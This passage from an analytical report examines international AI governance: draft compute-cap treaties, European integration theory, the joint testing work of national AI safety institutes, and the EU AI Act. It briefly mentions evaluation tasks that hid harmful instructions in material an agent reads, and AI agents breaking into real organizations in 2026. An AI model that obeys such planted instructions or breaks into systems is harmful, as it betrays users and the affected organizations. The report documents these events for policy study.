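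Negotiators had spent six years on a protocol for inspections to enforce the ban on biological weapons, and it was nearly complete when the United States rejected it in July 2001. That autumn, anthrax sent through the American post killed five people. The draft was still available, and its supporters might have expected such a focusing event to help them, but in December the United States proposed ending the negotiations altogether.

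Three texts drafted in advance had very different outcomes within a few months. The one that succeeded was acceptable to all five permanent members of the Security Council, and the Council could impose it without waiting for ratification.

### Draft treaties for AI

Most plans for an AI organization describe what it should do but leave out the legal text. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals, ranging from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce restrictions. It lists the choice between consensus and majority voting among the open questions.

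Two published drafts go further and set out articles that governments could sign. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a short one, modelled partly on treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a longer text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. MIRI presents it as an illustration and calls its numbers guesses. A closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

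Both drafts limit the computation that developers may use to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

| | Miotti's draft | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; national regulation from 10²¹ | Ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model; monitoring from 10²² |
| Verification | States report large concentrations of hardware. | States move all but small groups of AI chips into declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors approve each monitored training run. |
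| Voting | No rule | The United States and China decide by consensus, and each can veto the technical staff's decisions. |
| Entry into force | 60 days after the second ratification | No article |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, during which the state gives up or disables its larger groups of chips |
| Left for later | The agency itself and the rules for inspections | Technical annexes, including an exact definition of AI chips |

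MIRI's limits on chips and on training work together. A developer could keep computing power equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside the declared sites. At full theoretical speed, those chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level. A developer trying to reach that level in secret would therefore have to train for years or use a larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

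These limits would end current frontier development. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed maximum. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less drastic approach, in which crossing a threshold would bring strict oversight instead of a ban. An announcement of the paper, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, mentions compulsory audits of models and information security. Governments might find this easier to accept, but they would still have to decide which audit findings would stop a project.

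MIRI's voting rule would give both founding powers a veto, which avoids the argument over the veto that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. MIRI points out that requiring consensus makes the rules hard to weaken, but it also makes them just as hard to tighten. Both drafts note that better algorithms will let developers do more with less computation, so the thresholds will need to fall. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either withheld approval, the treaty could drift, as the refugee definition did. Miotti would let the future agency adjust the thresholds, but does not say how it would decide.

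The rule on entry into force can also determine whether a treaty has any effect. Miotti's treaty could enter into force between two states that have no frontier developers, in which case it would restrict no frontier developers. Naming the states that must ratify would prevent this, but any one of them could then delay the treaty for all the others. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. MIRI's draft sets several deadlines that run from its entry into force, but doesn't specify when it enters into force.

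MIRI lists a crisis or near miss among the events that could prompt governments to act, but does not expect them to adopt the whole draft at once. In its scenario, the United States and China start with joint declarations and chip tracking. They then set up secure channels between officials and test verification methods before accepting limits on training.

No government has put forward either draft as its own, which sets AI apart from most of the historical cases. The Schuman Plan belonged to France, and the nuclear guidelines belonged to an international organization whose members could act on them. Governments have begun to produce texts on AI, but these are less detailed than the private drafts. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Finnish–Norwegian appeal of September 2026 does not specify the thresholds that would trigger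 intervention. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed a founding treaty in July, which might become a rival focal point to any UN-based plan. Private authors are still proposing governance models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, for example, argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

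The two draft treaties also assume that the crisis will come from a new and very capable model. A limit on training would do little about a financial crash that many smaller trading systems caused together, or about criminals using a model that is already public. Chatham House's modular design is meant to deal with uncertainty about what kind of crisis will occur, but somebody would still have to write the modules and persuade a government to sponsor them.

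## Whether European integration theory applies to advanced AI

If a small AI body could grow into a strong one through spillover, a ready-made treaty would matter less. But most of the evidence for spillover comes from Western Europe, and neofunctionalists themselves listed conditions that other places might not meet.

### The conditions of 1964

Haas and Schmitter (1964) asked in *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration* whether an economic union automatically leads to a political one. They proposed nine conditions that make this more likely. Four describe the members before the union is founded: whether they are similar in size, how much they already trade and deal with each other, whether their societies are pluralist (with independent parties, companies and unions competing for influence), and whether their elites want compatible things. Two concern the founding itself: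 the governments' purposes and the powers they give the union. The other three are the style of decision-making, the growth of transactions after the founding, and how well governments adapt.

The table applies the first four conditions to four cases. The entries are rough judgements made in hindsight, not Haas and Schmitter's own scores.

| Condition | The Six, 1958 | Latin American Free Trade Association, 1960 | East African Community, 1967 | United States and China on AI, 2026 |
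|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | Three large states and three small | Brazil, Argentina and Mexico far larger than most others | Similar populations, but Kenya has most of the industry | Similar to each other, far ahead of everyone else |
| Dense transactions | High and rising | Low | High, with shared railways and ports | Much trade, but restrictions on AI chips and models |
| Pluralist societies | Yes | Uneven | Weak | Only the United States |
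| Agreement among elites | Mostly compatible economic aims | On industrialising, less on sharing the gains | Diverging as Tanzania turns to socialism | Little, beyond some shared fears |

Integration can succeed even when members are unequal in size. Prussia dominated the Zollverein, the customs union that preceded German unification in 1871. Haas and Schmitter attribute the union's success to Prussia's huge market and to Prussian officials who kept their partners satisfied, sometimes at a short-term loss. They add, however, that the members learned how much they depended on each other only through a short war.

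In his part of *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, Haas wrote that the first task chosen for integration should be specific and affect people's welfare. It should also be impossible to complete without new powers. Uniform road signs are specific enough, but too little depends on them. He expected joint defence to produce less spillover than a common market. His theory was weakest where members had very different elites and few shared aims. There he expected only minimal cooperation unless members suddenly recognised a common danger, as in a crisis.

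His forecasts had mixed success. He rightly doubted that the Arab League and the Organization of American States would integrate much. But he thought the Six might achieve political union in economic and social matters by the end of the 1960s, and they fell well short. He also saw an integrated communist economy taking shape in Eastern Europe, but the communist states' economic organization dissolved in 1991. In both cases, he overestimated integration in a region where he thought the conditions were fairly good.

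### Latin America and East Africa

Latin American governments tried several versions of economic integration. Malamud and Schmitter (2007), in *The Experience of European Integration and the Potential for Integration*, report that the Latin American Free Trade Association of 1960 performed so poorly that its members replaced it twenty years later. The Central American Common Market, also founded in 1960, looked more promising because trade among its five members grew quickly. Yet according to *Regional Integration* (1969), a review of the theory's first decade, Central America had become neither more nor less integrated politically. Two members, El Salvador and Honduras, went to war in July 1969. Malamud (2005), in *Spillover in European and South American Integration*, names the market's crisis as one reason scholars lost confidence in neofunctionalism.

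The Andean Pact of 1969 came closest to the European design. It had a commission that could decide most matters by majority vote and a secretariat whose resolutions formally bound the members. It did fairly well at first, but Chile left in 1976 and the remaining members abandoned the original timetable. Malamud and Schmitter blame unequal gains, political instability, a lack of leadership and members' failure to carry out common decisions. Governments responded in 1979 by creating a court and a parliament, which added to the organization's formal authority but had little real influence and did not fix these problems.

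Malamud also asks how interest groups could push integration forward in a region without strong common institutions. In Mercosur, which Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991, presidents controlled the process from the start. Companies that wanted something from the bloc had to persuade their own president. A similar arrangement for AI would leave the international body's secretariat with few allies.

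East Africa is a harder case for neofunctionalism because its countries already shared many linked tasks, which should have created strong pressure for more integration. Mahiga, in *The Pitfalls and Promises of Regional Integration in East Africa*, dates cooperation between Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania to 1902, under British rule, and ranks its scope and authority high among schemes in poorer countries. At independence the three countries shared railways, ports, an airline, a postal service and a currency. Yet they introduced separate currencies in 1966. The next year they founded the East African Community to reorganize their remaining cooperation, but according to Hazlewood's *The East African Community* (1988), it had collapsed by about mid-1977.

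Mwase, in *Regional Economic Integration and the Unequal Sharing of Benefits*, traces the collapse to the unequal division of gains. Muinde (2025), in *Why EAC's vision of full economic integration remains a pipe dream*, cites studies for the International Monetary Fund and the UN that reached the same conclusion. Industry concentrated in Kenya and sold its products to Tanzania and Uganda. The 1967 treaty offered those two countries some compensation, including a development bank that favoured them, but not enough to satisfy them. Political conflict made matters worse after Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971. Tanzania's president refused to meet him, so the three presidents could no longer take joint decisions.

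Haas and Schmitter had allowed for this outcome. They argued that unequal gains cause an institutional crisis, after which members may either expand or reduce the centre's role. This explains East Africa reasonably well, but it gives a government little help in predicting which will happen. The problem is relevant to AI because the profits and military advantages go mainly to two countries.

Neofunctionalists also learned from work outside Europe how many favourable conditions they had taken for granted. Schmitter notes that NATO handled Western Europe's external security, which kept a very divisive subject off the Community's agenda. He and Malamud doubt that European integration would have begun without American support. No outside power could sponsor an agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

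### Seventy-six organizations over sixty years

*A Theory of International Organization* (2019), by Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks, offers broader evidence on whether international bodies grow. It uses annual data on 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010. The authors counted how many of 25 policy areas each organization covered and used its formal rules to score its authority on delegation and pooling. Delegation is how much say independent bodies such as secretariats and courts have in decisions and disputes. Pooling is how far states give up their individual vetoes, for instance by accepting majority votes that bind them without separate ratification.

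International organizations outside Europe often grew in scope too, but this depended on their type. General-purpose organizations, most of them regional, tended to add policy areas over the decades, while those that governments had founded for a particular task mostly stayed narrow. Delegation increased on average, and pooling changed much less. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks explain the difference between the two types by a sense of community. Governments whose people feel they have something in common are readier to sign open-ended agreements and work out the details later, whereas governments without that trust prefer a contract for a specific job.

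This supports the 1964 conditions better than the idea that cooperation naturally expands. A worldwide AI body would be a task-specific organization whose members have little in common, so it would most likely stay narrow.

The averages also don't show whether any one organization grew gradually. Suppose each of the 76 organizations had a single major reform at a random point in the sixty years. There would be slightly more than one reform a year, and the average would rise fairly smoothly even though every organization had changed in one jump. Researchers have to look at individual histories to distinguish steady spillover from rare upheavals.

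The scores measure formal powers, which can differ greatly from what a body achieves. Malamud and Schmitter rank the Andean Community, the Pact's successor, second only to the European Union in formal institutions, but find its economic record far less impressive. Organizations can also copy institutions from each other. In a 2021 book, Lenz argues that the European Union's example influenced the design of other regional organizations. A parliament or court copied from Europe may be weak evidence that the organization's own tasks created pressure for one.

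### Euratom

Nuclear energy in the 1950s resembled AI more closely than coal and steel did. Governments expected it to transform their economies, it had obvious military uses, and the United States had a large lead. Monnet favoured a common atomic programme partly because the industry was so new that few companies or ministries had interests to protect.

Niemann and Schmitter describe Euratom as spillover from coal and steel. Haas traced it more specifically to the Coal and Steel Community's inability to resolve a major fuel crisis. The Suez crisis of 1956 then interrupted oil supplies and strengthened the case for a new source of energy. In May 1957, three experts appointed by the six governments recommended building 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity within ten years.

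The Euratom treaty, which took effect in January 1958, gave a common agency the exclusive right to sign supply contracts for nuclear materials. Euratom became the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, although companies kept the right to use them. Its inspectors could enter civil plants to check that nobody had diverted the material. It also had its own research programme and laboratories.

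Military uses limited these powers from the beginning. Monnet and his allies wanted the members to renounce nuclear weapons, but France would not give up the option. The treaty therefore exempted material meant for defence from inspection. France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

National programmes soon took over the civil work too. France had wanted a joint uranium enrichment plant, but its partners lost interest once the United States offered them cheap enriched uranium. France then built its own plant, mainly for weapons. It also developed reactors that ran on natural uranium, while West German companies worked with American designs. Governments wanted Euratom's research money to benefit their own laboratories. When the second five-year research programme ended in 1967, ministers could not agree on a full successor and relied on short-term programmes. Nuclear capacity that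 year was a small fraction of the experts' target, partly because oil had become cheap again.

Étienne Hirsch, Euratom's president from 1959, tried to defend its independence, and in 1962 de Gaulle's government refused to support him for another term. When some members later wanted to cooperate on uranium enrichment, they did so outside Euratom, which Schmitter would call spill-around. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which was not yet a member, signed a treaty for one joint venture in 1970, and France led another from 1973.

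Euratom's inspectors, now part of the European Commission, still check civil nuclear material throughout the Union, including in France. The founding treaty gave them this authority, which survived even as the wider project stalled. The exemption for defence also survived. Euratom's history therefore fits path dependence better than spillover, since the founders' choices had lasting effects and later cooperation added little to the organization's authority.

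It also weakens the common argument for acting early on AI because few people have a stake in a technology while it is new. Governments built national nuclear programmes within a few years, and the people running them had reasons to resist a common programme. The leading AI states already have large domestic industries.

### How AI differs from the European case

**Two rival powers.** Malamud and Schmitter think integration works better with two leading members, as with France and Germany, than with one or three. But the leaders must carry more than their share of the burden and not use all their power. Defeat in the Second World War made Germany unusually willing to do this. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to restrict its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers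 that determine how a trained model behaves. The rivalry mainly weakens cultivated spillover, since a secretariat cannot broker a package between governments that don't want a deal. It also weakens the critical-juncture account, because either power can block the creation of an international body as easily as its expansion. A shock that frightens both could still change their positions faster than routine meetings would.

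The coal and steel industries had many companies and strong trade unions, which could form alliances across borders. In AI, a handful of private companies hold most of the expertise and can lobby their own governments directly. Chatham House notes that Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute in 2023, less than the major developers spend in a week. Officials therefore depend on companies for information, which makes cultivated spillover harder. The effect on political spillover is less clear, because a few large companies could organise support for common rules quickly but withdraw it just as quickly. This concentration weakens the critical-juncture account less, since an agreement among a few people can settle more when so few companies matter.

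**Secrecy and military value.** Shared testing creates functional pressure for shared access, because inspectors cannot verify a result without seeing how a developer obtained it. But if the model has military uses, the government may accept an incomplete test rather than allow more access. Secrecy therefore weakens functional spillover where it would otherwise be strongest. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be practically impossible.

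Secrecy also makes it harder to found a central AI body, but not impossible. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory. The treaty created rules but no central organization, so even a successful response to a crisis may produce much less than an AI inspectorate.

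**Rapid technical change.** AI developers may release several generations of models in the time that interest groups and officials need to get used to a new institution. This weakens political spillover most, and cultivated spillover to a lesser degree. Fast change might strengthen functional pressure by making a testing standard obsolete soon after governments adopt it, but members could instead leave the outdated standard in place. It also creates a problem for the critical-juncture account, because governments might quickly found a body whose lasting rules were written for technology that soon becomes outdated.

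AI developers and users have no international court with powers like those of the European Court of Justice. This weakens functional spillover through litigation and the cultivated spillover that judges can produce, though the Andean experience suggests that a court alone would not be enough to produce spillover. The lack of a court does little to weaken the critical-juncture account of how a body begins, because founders can create a court at the same time, but it matters more for whether anyone obeys the rules afterwards.

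**The main parties do not share a market.** European companies wanted common rules because they sold across the Community. American and Chinese developers have much less to gain from a common standard while both governments restrict trade in advanced chips and models. Officials also have fewer economic concessions to combine into a package. The lack of a shared market weakens functional and political spillover, but it matters less if states found the body in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests even though they traded very little.

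### The case for applying the theory anyway

AI has the interdependence that Haas looked for. Criminals in one country can use a model from another to attack computers in a third. A government cannot reduce this risk by regulating only its own developers. An incident-reporting system could reveal such attacks, but investigators would then need common definitions, access to technical records and a way to protect confidential information. Each need would give governments a reason to cooperate on another task.

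Testing creates similar links. Suppose Japan and Britain test the same model with different methods and disagree about whether it can help someone build a weapon. They will probably want to compare methods, and the developer will not want to pay for two sets of tests. If they agree to accept each other's results, each will want assurance that the other's laboratories are competent and independent. Testing also fits Haas's description of a promising task better than basic incident reporting does, because a specific test result could decide whether a valuable product reaches the market.

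Some companies also want common rules, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council. Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but warns that the code is highly contested and vulnerable to political pressure. This support could become political spillover, but it is not yet good evidence of spillover, because a developer may just want rules that bind its competitors.

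Scholars disagree about whether common interests are enough for integration. Malamud and Schmitter argue that converging interests drive it and that a shared identity is unnecessary, since Europe integrated despite its many languages and history of war. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks put more weight on community. The dispute affects what to expect from Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that Chatham House describes as a partnership based on supply chains and economic advantage rather than democratic solidarity. Governments that cooperate on chips might go on to cooperate on testing if interests are enough, but such a coalition may stay narrow if trust is essential.

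Neofunctionalism is most useful for AI in explaining where pressure for more cooperation comes from. Its early prediction that governments will respond by strengthening the central organization has much less support outside the European Community. Schmitter's later list of outcomes, in which an organization may stay as it is or lose tasks to a separate body, is a better guide. Democracies that trade heavily and trust each other's laboratories meet several of the theory's conditions for integration, whereas the United States and China, as a pair, meet few.

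Haas thought that successful integration could draw in outsiders, as the common market drew in Britain. A group of democracies with a common testing system might attract countries that want to buy their models or sell to their customers. China has a large market and its own developers, so it would lose less from exclusion. It also has an alternative in the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

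## Testing spillover on the international AI bodies created since 2023

Nine countries and the European Union test AI models together through a network of government institutes. Most members are democracies that trade heavily with one another, so spillover should work there if it works anywhere in international AI governance. The network is only two years old, whereas Haas published his study of the Coal and Steel Community six years after the Community started work. Limited growth so far is therefore weak evidence against his theory, but researchers can already ask what caused the growth that has occurred.

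### The summits and the founding of the network

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to TIME, the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes there, to give themselves the technical means to evaluate the most advanced models. Other countries followed, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to connect the institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but that Kenya took the last place. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

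The network of national AI institutes is better described as "layering" than as spillover, even though a summit led to the institutes and the institutes led to the network. Spillover requires a definite problem in the existing task, and in May 2024 the institutes had hardly begun to test models. Governments placed the network on top of their national bodies because they planned to cooperate, and found out afterwards where their methods clashed.

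The summits have taken on more subjects without gaining any authority. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. A year later, India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. Switzerland has set two priorities for the Geneva summit in June 2027, prosperity for all and the trustworthy and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

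Switzerland also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue. So far each host has chosen its own agenda and organisers. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has budgeted nearly 6 million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge. The summit series has never had a permanent secretariat, which could have pressed governments to build on each summit's promises, as Haas expected the Commission to do.

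### Joint tests and common methods

The best evidence of functional spillover comes from the network's first joint test. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 percent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, and traced the gap to their limits on answer length and the way their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2 percent.

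The gap was larger on a reading test, where the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, whose institute had spent more time refining its instructions to the model. Gaps this large keep governments from relying on each other's results, and functional spillover starts from this kind of pressure.

Later tests examined problems found in earlier ones. In the pilot, the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and members concluded that native speakers could help. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

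The third exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes ran in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful, some hid a harmful instruction in material the agent had to read, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. The previous exercise had used one AI model to grade the answers, so this one used two and compared both with human graders. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity, and the European Commission's AI Office was one of three members to run those tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

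Common methods followed more slowly. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed, such as stating a test's purpose in advance, and five they had not settled. The members met again in Seoul in July, when they completed their first guidance document, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

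That document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals with the problems that the pilot uncovered. It recommends that evaluators score every model by the same criteria and record the settings they used. Evaluators who refine their instructions to get the best performance from a model should do so on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for refining and 20 to 30 percent for the final result.

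Joint testing therefore created pressure for common methods, and members responded. But this is a weak case of spillover, because the institutes had already said in 2024 that they wanted to build common best practices. The guidance implements the founders' plan, much as the High Authority's work on transport rates implemented the 1951 treaty.

The guidance also gave the network no new authority. It is voluntary advice for third-party evaluators, and it does not cover how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. A central AI body would have to settle that disagreement.

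The guidance also leaves out tests of agents, although agents caused the most serious AI incidents of 2026. Members plan to work on agents next, and the guidance will drift unless they fill this gap.

The United States helped lead the first joint test but is not among the participants named for the other two. It is still a member, and the guidance builds largely on a document from its standards agency, NIST. But if the country with most of the leading developers stays out of the joint tests, other members learn less about how its institute would judge a model.

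### Incident reports and access to models

Joint testing has not led to a common system for sharing incident reports. One of the five unsettled questions in February was what evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about methods, while withholding details that might help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

Most of the developments on incident reporting came from outside the network. In October 2026 an American task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The month before, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi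 meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational. China does not belong to the network, so the mechanism is a new arrangement between two governments.

A renewed partnership between Britain and Canada is a better candidate for spillover because it builds on ties between two institutes in the network. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), it covers sharing information on the risks of frontier AI, while staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are still only possibilities. The new work is close to what Schmitter called spill-around, because it takes place beside the network and doesn't add to the network's authority.

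Access to unreleased models has depended on companies' consent from the start. The pilot avoided the issue by using a model that anyone can download. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes agreements that gave the American institute early access but had no legal force. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The British institute also has no legal power to make a company share an unreleased model.

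Britain temporarily lost some of its access to new AI models for safety tests in 2026. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that countries relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

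This was spillback, followed by a return to roughly the earlier position. If spillover had occurred, the loss might have led the institutes to demand a common right of access, but there is no sign that they did. One government negotiated for its own institute, as liberal intergovernmentalists would expect.

### A new name and purpose for the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members in its mission statement as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

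Domestic politics probably mattered too. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the American institute's partner consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026 and that its new tasks include promoting the use of American AI.

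This is conversion, since members kept the organization and turned it towards measurement that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Mahoney and Thelen would expect conversion here, because the mission statement was loosely worded and its defenders had no strong veto. The members' work changed less than the organization's name did. They had worked on testing methods from the start, and they published their tests of fraud and cyberattacks under the new name. Dropping the word "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

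The network still has only its ten founding members, although India has since hosted a summit and seemed an obvious candidate to join. Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025. The report on the third joint test lists about 70 contributors from the participating countries, but they work for national bodies rather than for the network. The network therefore lacks the independent staff that cultivated spillover requires.

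### What companies and officials have asked for

The appeals by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for common standards and verification are weak evidence of political spillover. OpenAI suggested an international agency in May 2023, before any of the institutes existed, so that demand cannot have come from working with them.

In November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a common text at a remote meeting convened by President Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says that the developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and that a public directory would collect non-sensitive evaluation results. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The accompanying *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs,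 states that no government, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. This supports cooperation but does not commit anyone to accept binding decisions.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports more exchanges on assessing risk, but stressed at the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Neither position amounts to support for a body that could overrule a government.

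Support for stronger powers comes mainly from researchers. About 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October for an international body that would set standards for containing advanced models and keep a register of security incidents. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Their letter followed a series of incidents, so it is better evidence for the effect of shocks than for spillover from joint testing. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants to connect the institutes with the UN Scientific Panel. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped found. Her proposal builds on the network's work, but it would join two advisory bodies without giving either authority over developers.

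Cooperation on chips has not yet extended to testing either. Six of the network's ten members signed a Pax Silica declaration in November 2026. VOA says it covers two areas, sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

The European Union has gone much further, but it already had a common legislature, an executive and a court. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that may pose systemic risks. The law presumes such risks when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.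 Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge them in the Court of Justice.

The functional link here is the internal market, because 27 sets of national rules would make it costlier to sell one model across the Union. In spring 2023, action by Italy's data protection authority led to ChatGPT going offline there for about a month, while it stayed available in the rest of the Union. The AI Act's main legal basis is the treaty article that lets the Union harmonise national laws for the internal market.

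Spillover does not fully explain the Act, which was also shaped by an outside shock and by national governments. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament pushed for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatham House notes that France and Germany, concerned about competitiveness, then lobbied successfully to weaken them.

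Yet the same shock reached every advanced economy. Internationally, it led to summits, voluntary commitments and institutes with no power to compel, whereas in the EU it led to binding law. That difference is good evidence that existing institutions mattered. The pressure from the EU's internal market fits the concept of spillover, while the legal form fits layering, because legislators added rules on models to a law about the safety of AI products.

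Few other governments have copied the European approach. The size of the European market can lead companies or states elsewhere to adopt the Union's rules, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Chatham House finds that this has not yet happened in AI, because many likely followers have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States and China. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, resembles the European one more closely, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

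The Union may have more influence through companies, since most of the major developers have accepted its code of practice and may find it cheaper to use one testing procedure everywhere. The network's guidance also mentions the code's requirements for valid and reproducible tests, though only in a footnote. But developers can avoid the rules for a particular model by not offering it in Europe. The Union's ambitions are also limited. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

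### Tally of the steps since 2023

| Function | Position in early December 2026 | Classification | Closer to verification or binding decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | More subjects, no authority | Layering | No |
| Network of institutes | Same ten members as at its founding | Layering | Only as a forum |
| Joint tests | Three exercises, from mathematics problems to agents | Functional spillover in scope | Somewhat, by building skills |
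| Common methods | One voluntary guide, without agents | Weak functional spillover, with a risk of drift | Somewhat, by making results comparable |
| Purpose of the network | Measurement and adoption instead of safety | Conversion | No |
| Incident sharing | No common system; US–China channel not operational in mid-November | Fresh bargain | Not yet |
| Access to unreleased models | Britain lost access and regained it | Spillback, then restoration | No lasting gain |
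| EU powers over models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Spillover from the internal market, by layering | Yes, within the EU |

Testing and common methods grew, while incident sharing and access stalled. The worldwide bodies have gained some of the knowledge needed for verification, but they have no right to inspect a model and no power to act on what they find.

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) recommended strengthening the existing, weakly connected bodies instead of founding a central one. It argued that better coordination would support policy changes that reinforce one another. The joint tests provide some evidence for this on technical questions. But two years later Finlay still described the main efforts to build a scientific consensus as moving largely in isolation, and none of the steps outside the European Union has led a government to give up a veto.

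## Testing the critical-juncture account on the AI incidents of 2026

Historical institutionalists think governments give up a veto mainly during upheavals, so they would not expect joint tests to make governments do so. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several real organizations, and some of the people who build such systems asked for a way to slow their development. If the critical-juncture account is right, such a shock could have given governments options that years of technical cooperation had not.

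### The breaches and the calls to slow down

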